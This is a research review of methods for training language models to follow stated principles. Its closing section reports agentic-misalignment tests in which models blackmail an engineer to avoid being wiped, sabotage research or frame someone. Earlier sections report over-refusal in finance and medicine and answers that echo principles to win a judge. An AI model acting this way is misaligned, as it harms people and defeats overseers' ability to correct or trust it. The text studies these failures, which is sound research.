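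All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over larger, later ones. The formula concerns risk and doesn't justify impatience. But the constitution also describes a preference for modest, reliable pay, and the models could have learned a general preference for small, safe rewards from it.

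## Training 7B models to apply principles they have not seen

Most of the character-training experiments gave a model one constitution and removed it from the prompt for testing. Bell and colleagues kept a constitution in the prompt throughout, but changed it from one request to the next so that their models would learn to apply whatever principles they were given.

Applying a principle supplied in the prompt is a different ability from holding one. A model prompted to "respect people's privacy" only has to work out how the principle applies to the request. If the prompt doesn't mention privacy, the model must also notice that privacy is at stake and give it weight without being told to. Bell and colleagues mainly tested the first ability, as did earlier work on two methods they build on.

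### Two precursors

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, started from the idea that a pretrained model already weakly connects written principles with the behaviour that fits them. Their method, SAMI, strengthens this connection without critiques, revisions or preference labels. One model writes principles and their opposites, which the researchers combine into contrasting constitutions. The model being trained then answers each request under two of these constitutions, and training makes each answer more likely under the constitution it was written for than under the other.

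Suppose the model wrote answer $y_1$ to request $x$ with constitution $c_1$ in the prompt, and $c_2$ is the contrasting constitution. One part of the quantity that training increases is

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, c_1)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,\pi(y_1 \mid x, c_1) + \pi(y_1 \mid x, c_2)\,]},$$

where $\pi(y_1 \mid x, c_1)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer under $c_1$. If the answer is equally likely under both constitutions, the expression is zero. If it is three times as likely under its own, the value is about 0.41, and the maximum is about 0.69. A second part compares the two answers under the same constitution. Averaged over many requests, the two parts give a lower bound on the *mutual information* between constitutions and answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

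A polite opening that is equally likely under both constitutions cancels out of the expression above. DPO on drafts and revisions has no such safeguard. But SAMI also rewards answers that repeat the constitution's wording, because the wording reveals which constitution was used. After training with a principle that called for "detailed and insightful" answers, Mistral 7B introduced a pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful", although the recipe was nearly the same as before. When a user asked for pranks with a pen, the untrained model refused. The trained one began with "As per the constitution" and then suggested harmless pranks, which is what the constitution called for.

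The final Mistral model needed only six updates on 768 examples. GPT-4, which saw the principles, preferred it to the untrained version in 66% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 77% on provocative ones. These comparisons used principles from training. Fränken and colleagues tested held-out principles only on Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, which they trained on 15 principles for summaries, keeping back five. The trained model's win rate over the original was 63% on the held-out principles and 60% on the training principles. When it could reason before summarizing, the rates were 67% and 68%. It did about equally well on both sets, but the held-out principles were mostly about style, requiring satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical or sarcastic summaries.

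Govande (2024), in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, had trouble making SAMI work on a small model's own output. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B's answers gave too weak a signal, so the instruction-tuned version wrote them instead. The resulting model beat a fine-tuned one in 58% of comparisons when the judge saw the principles, but only about half the time when it didn't. In a second experiment, with Mistral 7B, one principle was to think step by step. SAMI raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics by 1.1 percentage points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the longer answers raised it by 3.2.

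*Reflect*, a prompting method that Bell's group published in January 2026, has the model answer with the constitution in its prompt, then rate its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique and a revision. The team chose principles that models were unlikely to have learned in training, such as considering the consequences for seven generations or mentioning major events in US history. Mistral 7B violated 13.8% of the principles in one constitution before revision and 7.7% afterwards. With another constitution, the rate fell from 4.0% to 2.9%.

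In one conversation, a parent wanted to motivate a child to do chores. Mistral drafted a sensible checklist but gave it a 1 for history. Its revision recommended using the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad to explain teamwork. The advice is odd, but it follows the principle, and Mistral itself identified the lack of history in its draft.

### Teaching the process of revision

Reflect-Reasoning, Bell and colleagues' later method, trains a model to do all this in one output without step-by-step instructions. The team trained five models that could already follow instructions: three small ones (Olmo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct) and two larger ones (Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen 3.8 27B).

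The principles came from two collections of what people say they want from AI. The researchers randomly assigned 125 principles to training, 16 to testing and 16 to validation. Each prompt in the first phase contained 8 to 15 of the training principles. Many requests were provocative or were about controversial subjects, so following the principles was somewhat difficult.

In the first phase, the model being trained writes a draft, and GPT-4.1 decides whether to keep or revise it and gives a reason. If the draft needs revising, GPT-4.1 also writes the critique and the revision. In one example, a user wants help promoting separatist activities, and the draft is a blunt refusal. According to the critique, refusing is right, but the draft ignores the user's wish to advocate for a cause. The revision still declines to promote anything that may lead to conflict, but suggests community forums,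 educational campaigns and taking part in democratic processes.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the small model to reproduce the whole sequence, whereas standard Constitutional AI would keep only the revision. Bell and colleagues discarded some of the examples in which GPT-4.1 had left the draft unchanged, so that two thirds of the remaining examples contained a revision.

The second phase uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four outputs for each prompt, and training favours those with above-average rewards. A GPT model makes the comparisons. After weighting, the rewards are:

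- **Format:** up to 0.2 for using the required structure.
- **Draft:** 0.2 if the draft follows the principles better than the untrained model's answer, and −0.2 if it does worse. This discourages the model from writing a poor draft that is easy to improve.
- **Revision:** 0.2 if the final answer beats the draft, and −0.06 if it loses.
- **Both:** another 0.4 if the draft and the revision both win.
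- **Ranking:** between −0.2 and 0.2, depending on how the final answer ranks among the four.
- **Length:** a penalty of up to 0.1 for outputs longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

These numbers give the model a strong incentive to revise. If the draft has already beaten the untrained model's answer, a successful revision adds 0.6 and a failed one subtracts 0.06. Ignoring ties and the ranking, revising adds more than it subtracts on average even if it succeeds only one time in ten. For Mistral, the team removed the penalty for a failed revision. After training, the small models revised between 91% and 99% of their drafts, so their decision to keep or revise had become almost automatic.

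### New principles and new professions

Bell and colleagues tested each trained model against its original version in two conditions. In the first, the original had the principles in its system prompt. In the second, it also had instructions to critique and revise, in a slightly modified version of Reflect. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answer followed the principles better, and ties counted as half a win.

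On the 16 held-out principles, the five trained models had win rates of 82.5% to 94.7% over the system prompt and 66.8% to 86.9% over prompted critique. Tulu 8B had the highest rate in both comparisons. The table includes results for finance and medicine, where the principles came from professional codes of ethics.

| Model | Held-out principles, over prompted critique | Finance, over system prompt | Finance, over prompted critique | Medicine, over system prompt | Medicine, over prompted critique |
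|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 51.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% | 59.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (not small) | 84.5% | 73.2% | 71.8% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (not small) | 82.2% | 62.7% | 57.2% | 82.9% | 79.8% |

The small models did not consistently do worse than the larger ones. But each win rate compares a model only with its own original version, so a high win rate may partly reflect a weak starting point.

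The held-out principles also overlap with the 125 training principles. One requires "age-appropriate content", and a training principle requires age-appropriate communication. Others require the model to be friendly, reliable and honest, or to avoid racism, and all of these have near-equivalents in the training set. A model could succeed on these by learning only the training principles.

The professional codes are a harder test, since they cover matters such as insider information and referral fees. Mistral's win rate over the system prompt fell to 51.5% in finance, which is indistinguishable from chance. The other two small models still won clearly, but a win in these domains may depend mostly on how a refusal is phrased. Together, the five trained models refused 1,189 requests in finance and 1,358 in medicine. If each was tested on about as many requests as Tulu (just under 300 per domain),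 they refused around four fifths of the requests in finance and nine tenths in medicine.

The original models refused about as often as the trained ones, but the trained models were more likely to suggest an alternative based on the principles. In finance, they did so in 97% of refusals, compared with 71% for the system prompt. Suggesting an alternative is useful to the person asking, and some of the principles call for it. But an explanation followed by an alternative is also a format that a model can learn to add to any refusal.

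As a more direct measure, a judge rated each answer on every principle separately and counted low ratings as violations. Compared with the system prompt, training reduced the violation rate on held-out principles by 8.2 percentage points for Tulu, 5.3 for Olmo 7B and 2.7 for Mistral. All three also had fewer violations than with prompted critique. In finance and medicine, Tulu and Mistral still had fewer violations than with the system prompt, while Olmo 7B showed no clear change. Mistral's violations fell in finance even though its overall win rate there was very close to 50%, so training apparently prevented some serious failures without making its typical answer better.

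Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of Olmo 7B with their own version of Constitutional AI, which used one round of critique and revision followed by DPO. The table shows how often Reflect-Reasoning won against that copy.

| Test | Constitutional AI model sees the principles | It does not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out principles | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Medicine | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| Finance | 59.0% | 78.8% |

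Seeing the principles helped the Constitutional AI model do much better against Reflect-Reasoning in finance, but made no difference on the held-out principles. The model could evidently use a stated principle, so perhaps it already did most of what the held-out ones require. The Reflect-Reasoning answers on the held-out test were also about twice as long.

### Checking the judge

The researchers recruited 162 people to compare pairs of answers under the same principles. The paper is inconsistent about whether Olmo 7B or Tulu 8B wrote the answers. On held-out principles, raters preferred the trained model to the system-prompt baseline in all 29 cases with a clear majority. Its win rate against prompted critique was 76.8% over 28 cases.

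Claude agreed with the human majority in 96.6% of the first group but only 60.7% of the second. The second comparison was harder for people too, but Claude also favored the trained model more often than they did. Across all individual judgments, people gave the trained model a win rate of 69.9% over prompted critique, while Claude gave it 83.7% on the same pairs. In finance the figures were 56.9% and 85.0%, and the human figure is too uncertain to rule out a tie. The human judgments therefore support the direction of the main result, but the win rates over prompted critique are probably too high.

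In law, the disagreement between the judge and the raters was reversed. Claude's verdicts showed little or no benefit for Olmo 7B and Mistral, while people preferred the trained model. The verdicts also changed sharply for one of the larger models when the legal principles increased from 12 to 53. Bell and colleagues did not trust the judge in this domain and moved the results to an appendix.

### Has the reasoning improved?

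Bell and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason more effectively about principles. But the small models may instead have learned a larger model's preferences, because their training used GPT-4.1's critiques and a GPT judge. To test this, the team repeated the second phase for Tulu 8B with the original Tulu as the judge.

| Version of Tulu 8B | Win rate over system prompt | Win rate over prompted critique |
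|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, judged by Tulu itself | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, judged by a GPT model | 94.7% | 86.9% |

About two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning remained without the larger judge. An 8B model can therefore learn something from its own verdicts, as in Kirkby and O'Neill's experiment with a 4B model. Distillation still contributed, because both versions had first learned the format from GPT-4.1's critiques and revisions.

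The gain could also come from revising more often. Olmo 7B revised 46.5% of its drafts under prompted critique and 96.9% after training. Bell and colleagues therefore compared the trained and prompted versions only on requests where both revised. Tulu's win rate on held-out principles barely changed, at 82.9%, and Mistral's was 76.9%. Olmo 7B's fell to 55.0%, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. Most of Olmo 7B's advantage seems to have come from revising when the prompted version kept its draft.

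Length may also explain some of the trained models' wins. The small models' final answers were 41% to 64% longer than those from prompted critique. When the researchers kept only the cases where both versions revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the prompted one, Tulu won 75.8%, Mistral 73.1% and Olmo 7B 45.2%. Each figure rests on 80 cases or fewer. The comparison with the system prompt has no such control, and the difference in length was larger there. Tulu's answers averaged 255 tokens after training and 84 before. The extra length isn't necessarily a flaw, since a longer answer has more room to satisfy a dozen principles, but some of Tulu's 94.7% may reflect thoroughness more than judgment.

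Tulu's and Mistral's revised answers improved, but this doesn't show that their critiques improved, because reinforcement learning also rewarded better drafts. A fairer test would give the trained and untrained versions the same draft to critique and revise. Training a copy to write a draft and a final answer with no critique in between would show whether the critique helps.

The reward is another reason for caution, because the judge compared drafts and final answers but never scored the critique. An accurate critique was therefore rewarded only if it led to a better answer. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that some final answers are unfaithful to the reasoning before them.

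The clearest evidence of a learned habit comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them was forgetful. The text identifies the person in half of the questions, and in the rest the correct answer is "unknown". Under the principles the researchers supplied, the model was supposed to rely on the context and answer "unknown" when the context was insufficient. When the context identified the person, the original model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and the trained model 5.4%.

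The team also tried a constitution that told the model to choose people by stereotype. The trained model again answered "unknown" almost every time, even when the text gave the answer. Ignoring those instructions is good for safety, but the same response violates the first constitution's principle about relying on context. These questions are conflict cases because the principle calls for a name while the sensitive subject suggests caution, and the trained model responded to the subject instead of the principle. Bell and colleagues don't specify which model they used for this test, although they used Tulu 8B for the neighbouring safety tests.

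### Without the principles in the prompt

The win rates on held-out principles don't measure whether a model would follow a principle without a reminder. A company that writes its own rules for an assistant may not need that ability, but Constitutional AI is meant to produce a model that follows its principles when no one mentions them.

Two of the safety tests included a condition without any principles. On HarmBench, Tulu 8B fulfilled 7.5% of harmful requests both before and after training, even though many of the training principles were about avoiding harm. There was little room for improvement, however, and the researchers had not designed the training to make the model refuse more harmful requests by default. On BBQ, the model became more cautious after training. It correctly answered "unknown" in 45.1% of the unclear cases, up from 25.7%, but its accuracy on the clear cases fell from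 86.9% to 80.0%.

Developers can train a model to hold a principle by showing the principle only to the teacher model, as in character training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version for safety rules. A stronger model receives a request with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The student learns to produce both from the request alone, so it has to supply the rules itself.

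*Reflect* tested a simpler version with GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model whose size OpenAI has not published. The model was fine-tuned on 1,664 revised answers, with the constitution in half of the training prompts, and then tested without the constitution. Its average score for following the 12 unusual principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. A version trained with DPO reached only 1.70, but it was trained at a much lower learning rate.

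The fine-tuned model's score of 4.60 is weaker evidence that it held the principles than it looks, because most of the 12 ask for something a model could add to almost any answer, such as a poetic image, a historical parallel or a thought for future generations. A model could satisfy them by following a memorized recipe, and the researchers note that their judge probably favoured answers that listed the principles explicitly. Using the fine-tuned models for further critique and revision could also give worse results than using an ordinary model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned the structure of a good answer and mentioned the principles by name, so their self-evaluation missed faults in the substance.

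## Teaching rules by description instead of example

A model can answer questions about a principle correctly without acting on it. Chacón Menke and Tan's Qwen model, for example, identified harmful options in a multiple-choice test but often failed to identify the harm in its own answers. Baines, Bostock and colleagues studied this gap under more controlled conditions in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They trained models on documents about rules rather than on self-critique. Their three main models had between 12 billion and about 110 billion parameters, so none was small, but they also tested one with 4 billion.

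This kind of training is called *midtraining* because it comes after pretraining and before a model learns to act as an assistant. The documents look like ordinary memos, articles and manuals. Developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation, so they hope that a model trained on descriptions of a rule will also follow it in situations that no example covers. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this hope. Two models in the study went through identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents.

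### A task with two possible rules

Baines and colleagues wanted rules that no model had met in pretraining, so they invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can follow one of two rules. The profit rule gives each voyage to the cheapest crew. The other rule is a charter that ignores price. Under the charter, a crew qualifies only if it:

- has a skill rating at least as high as the voyage's difficulty
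- has completed fewer than three voyages that week
- holds the specialty that the voyage requires, if there is one

The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew with the longest wait since its last voyage, then the most deferrals that quarter, and finally the lowest registry rank.

In one published example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. All five crews hold the required specialty and are tied on voyages this year, waiting time and deferrals. Each quote is the sum of a fixed fee, a daily rate per sailor and a supplement for the specialty. Kest's quote is 40 + (3 × 5 × 20) + 65 = 405 coins.

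| Crew | Skill | Voyages this week | Registry rank | Total quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 2 | 8 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 1 | 27 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 1 | 7 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 0 | 19 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 2 | 34 | 890 |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and is also the cheapest, so both rules select it. The answer in the training data is a single line naming the crew, which doesn't show which rule produced it.

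If Uvara's fixed fee were 35 coins instead of 235, its quote would fall to 310, and the profit rule would select Uvara. Under the charter, the voyage would still go to Kest, because Uvara's skill rating is too low. This would make the docket a conflict case. The researchers could create such cases by changing only the prices. In their tests, the charter's choice cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew.

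### Documents first, examples later

The training had three stages. In the first, a pretrained model was trained on documents about AI clerks who follow the charter. Other language models generated these documents, which numbered about 47,600 and included incident reports, email threads and textbook chapters. The larger models made four passes through the whole set, or 190 million tokens, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Other copies were trained on documents about clerks who maximize profit. A control copy was trained only on ordinary text of the same total length.

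The second stage gave every copy the same general training in following instructions. The third used 8,192 dispatch examples to teach the task. In the main version, all were ambiguous, like the original docket with Kest. In other versions, the researchers replaced 164 of them (2%) with conflict cases whose answers all favoured the same rule. They also trained some copies only on conflict cases answered according to the charter.

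The table shows how often the models followed the charter in new conflict cases. The 4B and 12B models were trained on 50 million tokens of documents, and the two larger models on 190 million.

| Model and first-stage reading | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter | All favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, charter | 12% | 12% | 26% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B, control | 9% | 12% | 11% | 96% |
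| Gemma 3 12B, charter | 65% | 9% | 88% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B, control | 22% | 8% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B, charter | 75% | 5% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B, control | 43% | 10% | 85% | 96% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B), charter | 90% | 13% | 92% | 98% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B), control | 37% | 5% | 77% | 98% |

### How 164 examples outweighed the documents

Given examples that fitted both rules equally well, the charter-trained GLM followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the control, so the documents had largely determined which rule the model adopted. But when 164 examples favoured profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Another copy, trained on a billion tokens about the charter, did little better, at 17%.

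The result is less strange given that the other 98% of the 8,192 examples fit both rules. In the remaining 164, the correct answer was always the cheapest crew, even though the charter required a different one. Fine-tuning therefore pushed consistently towards profit, and the control models already leaned that way.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. Most of the documents' effect also disappeared when the researchers used a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured profit and another 10% favoured the charter, so that neither rule fitted every example.

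The paper describes the 2% result as a reversal in both directions, but the copy of GLM trained on text about profit changed less. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38%.

The charter-trained models also became sensitive to price. After ambiguous examples, they followed the charter about equally often however much it cost. After the 2% of examples that favoured profit, they followed it much less often as the price difference grew. The charter apparently still somewhat influenced their choices, but mostly when the price difference was small.

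Training the 12B model on 50 million tokens about the charter raised its adherence from 22% to 65%. The control, which had seen no text about the charter, improved by the same amount after training on 164 examples.

The documents offered more protection when Baines and colleagues repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues. The experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-32B, which isn't a small model, would take harmful actions when working as an agent. Most of the fine-tuning examples openly supported the rules instead of being ambiguous. When 2% of the examples contradicted the rules, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% without the documents. The documents still helped, but a small number of bad examples removed a good part of the benefit. With 20% bad examples, the model trained on the documents reached 67%, the same rate as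 before any of this training.

### Reciting the charter and choosing the cheapest crew

The team then compared two charter-trained copies of GLM in conversation. One had learned the task from ambiguous examples, and the other from a set in which 2% of the examples favoured profit. Some questions covered all seven clauses on who gets a voyage and asked how the model would select a crew. Others had nothing to do with ships, such as one about who should get an order when a fairness policy favours one supplier but another is cheaper.

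One copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. Someone who only talked to them would not have noticed the difference, because both showed about the same knowledge of the charter and about the same stated preference for rules over profit.

Prompting the charter-trained Gemma 27B to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, didn't clearly improve its adherence either. Adherence improved only when the prompt contained the full rules. This recalls the difference between applying a principle supplied in the prompt, which Bell and colleagues mainly tested, and following one without a reminder.

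The researchers also tested a variation closer to the revisions used in self-critique training, which often state a reason. They added phrases to the 12B model's training answers that presented the decision in the charter's terms, such as "Registry precedence preserved". This had no strong effect on what the model did in conflict cases.

The same gap appeared in written reasoning. For this test, the team used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and replaced the worked answers with reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases. When the models answered without reasoning first, the charter-trained and control versions differed by only 8 percentage points, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. When it could reason, the charter-trained version often used the charter to narrow the options. It sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the documents, then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The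 researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### Clauses that no example demonstrated

The fine-tuning examples so far were either ambiguous or included some that favoured the wrong rule. Baines and colleagues also tested a more favourable situation, in which every example followed the charter but only five of its seven clauses affected the answer. The other two, the weekly limit and the comparison of deferrals, appeared in the documents but never decided an example, so they are held-out principles.

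In the docket above, such a clause can change the correct choice. Suppose Ilyan had a skill rating of 4 and had already completed three voyages this week. A model that had learned only the five demonstrated clauses would choose Ilyan, whose registry rank is one place lower than Kest's. But the weekly limit disqualifies Ilyan, so the voyage should go to Kest.

On the five demonstrated clauses, the control models did as well as the charter-trained ones, so the examples were enough to teach those clauses without the documents. On the two held-out clauses, training on documents about the charter raised adherence from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 27B.

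GLM clearly learned something from the documents that it didn't learn from the examples. But even with about 110 billion parameters, it followed the two clauses only about half the time after training on tens of thousands of documents about the charter and thousands of examples that never contradicted it. Lack of knowledge probably isn't the reason, at least for GLM, because a charter-trained copy correctly listed all seven clauses, including these two, in a published answer from the conversation tests.

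### Describing a rule and working through a case

Even that gain depended partly on examples, because about half of the documents contained worked cases. One memo describes four crews tied at 14 voyages this year and 18 days since their last one. An operator had given a voyage to Foxstar because of its registry rank, but the memo explains that it belonged to Pearltide, which had four deferrals to Foxstar's two. A matching memo on the same clause explains why deferrals come before registry rank and what clerks must do when they find a mistake, but it doesn't take a case through to a decision.

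To see how much the worked cases mattered, the researchers replaced those for the two held-out clauses with the same amount of description. The gain from the documents shrank in both GLM and Gemma 27B. The paper puts the reduction at "a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean the share of the gain that was lost or the share that remained. GLM's gain would have fallen from 34 percentage points to 9 and Gemma's from 11 to 7 if the factors are the shares lost, or to 25 and 4 if they are the shares that remained.

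A second experiment produced clearer figures. The team removed every clause's worked cases from the documents for Gemma 12B, then fine-tuned the model on ambiguous examples as before.

| What Gemma 12B read | Charter followed in conflict cases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 22% |
| Descriptions of the charter | 37% |
| Descriptions and worked cases | 65% |

Description alone produced about a third of the gain, so a model can learn more from a described rule than how to recite it. But the descriptions included some examples, so pure description might have done even worse. The memo about deferrals mentions in passing that a crew with three deferrals must come before a crew with one, and the instructions for writing such documents allowed short illustrations like this.

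Neither version of the 12B model improved much on the two held-out clauses, so the worked cases did not guarantee that the model would apply a clause left out of fine-tuning.

### An invented programming language

The second setting was "Python 4", a fictitious version of the programming language Python. The documents described eight unusual rules. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The other four appeared only in the documents, including writing AND and OR in capitals and writing large numbers with underscores, as in 12_000.

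The researchers then gave the models problems that each called for one particular rule. The table shows how often the models used that rule. None of these models is small, and the larger ones were trained on more documents.

| Model | Rules | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Demonstrated | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| | Not demonstrated | 48% | 25% | 9% |
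| Gemma 4 31B | Demonstrated | 39% | 91% | 88% |
| | Not demonstrated | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Demonstrated | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| | Not demonstrated | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The models lost rules they had already been using, whereas in the dispatch task they had failed to learn some rules fully. The examples didn't contradict the four lost rules, because the team had selected solutions in which none of them came up. The models may have learned a narrower pattern for Python 4 code from the examples, one that left out the undemonstrated rules. Smaller models lost more, but they had also read fewer documents. When all three models had read the same amount, the 12B model fell from 39% to 8% and GLM fell from 41% to 11%, so size alone doesn't explain the losses.

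Reinforcement learning worked somewhat better in one experiment. A 31B model that could reason and test its code went from almost never using the undemonstrated rules to using them about 20% of the time. Its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

An ordinary coding test would not have revealed the losses. During fine-tuning, the models solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules, but their own solutions nearly always avoided those rules. For example, they multiplied matrices without using Python 4's operator for it. A test of Constitutional AI that counts only refusals has the same weakness.

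### The 4B model

Baines and colleagues write that they left Gemma 3 4B out of their main comparisons because midtraining did not affect its behaviour at any dose. After ambiguous examples, it followed the charter 12% of the time if it had read about the charter, and 9% if it had read about profit or had read only ordinary text. It could do the task, reaching 94% when every example favoured the charter, but it usually chose the cheapest crew when the examples allowed it.

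One result in the table doesn't quite fit their description. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the version trained on documents about the charter followed it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the control. The documents and the examples may have had an effect together that neither had alone. This is only a hint, because there was one training run per version, but it is a reason not to conclude that a 4B model gains nothing from documents about rules.

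It is also unclear whether the 4B model failed to learn the charter or learned it without using it, because the team reports the conversation tests only for GLM. The difference matters for distinguishing imitation from internalization. If the model doesn't know a rule well enough to state it, more or clearer documents might help. If it can state the rule but still picks the cheapest crew, it has the same problem as GLM.

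The 12B model did respond to the documents, so in this task the effect appears somewhere between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Most open replications of Constitutional AI used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in the middle of that range.

Li and colleagues worked in this range, with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy on documents that connected a liking for cream cheese with affordability and the other on documents that connected it with America, then fine-tuned both to like cream cheese. Baines and colleagues ran an approximate replication with Llama and five other models, testing whether the documents and the fine-tuning together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. They found a clear effect of this kind in six of twelve comparisons and a marginal one in a seventh. Llama showed it for America but not for affordability. An 8B model can evidently learn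 a broader value from such documents, but not reliably.

### What carries over to self-critique training

Most of the results come from a single training run per condition. The researchers tested each model on 3,000 dispatch decisions, which measures that model precisely but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. Both main settings are simple and artificial. The general training in the second stage was much shorter than usual, and the researchers followed public methods but expect AI companies to have better ones.

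Results from the companies' own larger models are mixed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the benefit shrank as the tests became less like the training data and disappeared when the model worked as an agent. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, found that documents helped Google's Gemini 3 Flash on most tests. Anthropic reports lasting improvements in Claude.

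The charter's rules are also less familiar than most principles in a constitution. Pretraining would not prepare a model to follow rules about quarterly deferrals, but even a small model has been trained on many stories about betrayed secrets and stolen goods. Those stories could serve as the demonstrations that the charter lacked. A small model may therefore apply a principle against invading people's privacy to new cases more easily than a clause about registry ranks, and the dispatch results probably underestimate what it can do with familiar principles.

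The ambiguous examples are more comparable to self-critique training. Most revisions in the open replications fit a rule such as "refuse when the request sounds harmful" about as well as they fit the principle, just as the dispatch examples fitted the profit rule. Fine-tuning on such data does little to favor the principle over the simpler rule. Which one the model learns may depend on its earlier training or on a few unusual examples.

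Some of those unusual examples will be mistakes, such as the sarcastic revision that insulted a user who wanted a Spanish word. Faulty revisions may not ruin a dataset just because they make up 2% of it. The 164 dispatch examples all favoured the same competing rule, whereas a small model's mistakes may not favour any single rule. Mistakes are more dangerous when they are consistent, for example if a model keeps treating harmless requests as harmful because they contain an alarming word.

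Developers could use the same sensitivity by deliberately adding conflict cases, such as one in which a router's owner asks how to hack into it and gets help. In the dispatch task, 164 well-chosen examples raised the 12B control's adherence to the charter by 43 percentage points without any documents. The same examples raised the 4B control's adherence by only two points, so a small model might need a much larger share of such cases.

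## Training on reasons in larger models

In the dispatch experiments, documents about a rule had little effect once a few examples favoured a different rule. Anthropic has had more success with examples whose answers include the reasons for them. Its results are the strongest evidence that models can learn from reasons, but they come from commercial models that almost certainly have far more than 10 billion parameters, though Anthropic has not published their sizes.

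In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working as an agent harms people to reach its goal or prevent its own shutdown. In the best-known test, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

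### Correct actions and explained actions

The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. A judge model had removed every example in which the assistant misbehaved. The rate of harmful choices fell to 15%.

The team then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt and removed the instruction before training. The best version of the instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The new answers discussed ethics at greater length, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

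The comparison did not isolate the effect of giving reasons. In a published answer from the first set, an AI that inspects damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity". An answer from the second set explains that changing performance data would falsify records, then proposes documenting the problem and raising it through proper channels. Both answers give a reason, but the second gives more and offers an alternative. The extra instruction also asked for particular values, such as deference to humans, that would reduce blackmail by themselves.

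In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, which Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure because the choice requires knowledge of the grid and belongs with several departments. It recommends finding out why an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the steps that are easy to reverse.

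| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None of the data below | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, correct actions | 15% |
| Near-copies, with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The model learned from conversations about other people's decisions, but it also behaved better when it had to act itself. Copying familiar answers would not easily explain that improvement.

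However, the advice differed from the tests more in format than in subject. Claude wrote the scenarios after reading a summary of the problem, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. In a typical scenario, the user had a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking norms or evading oversight. The blackmail test is therefore a held-out case, but the advice covered the principles it tests.

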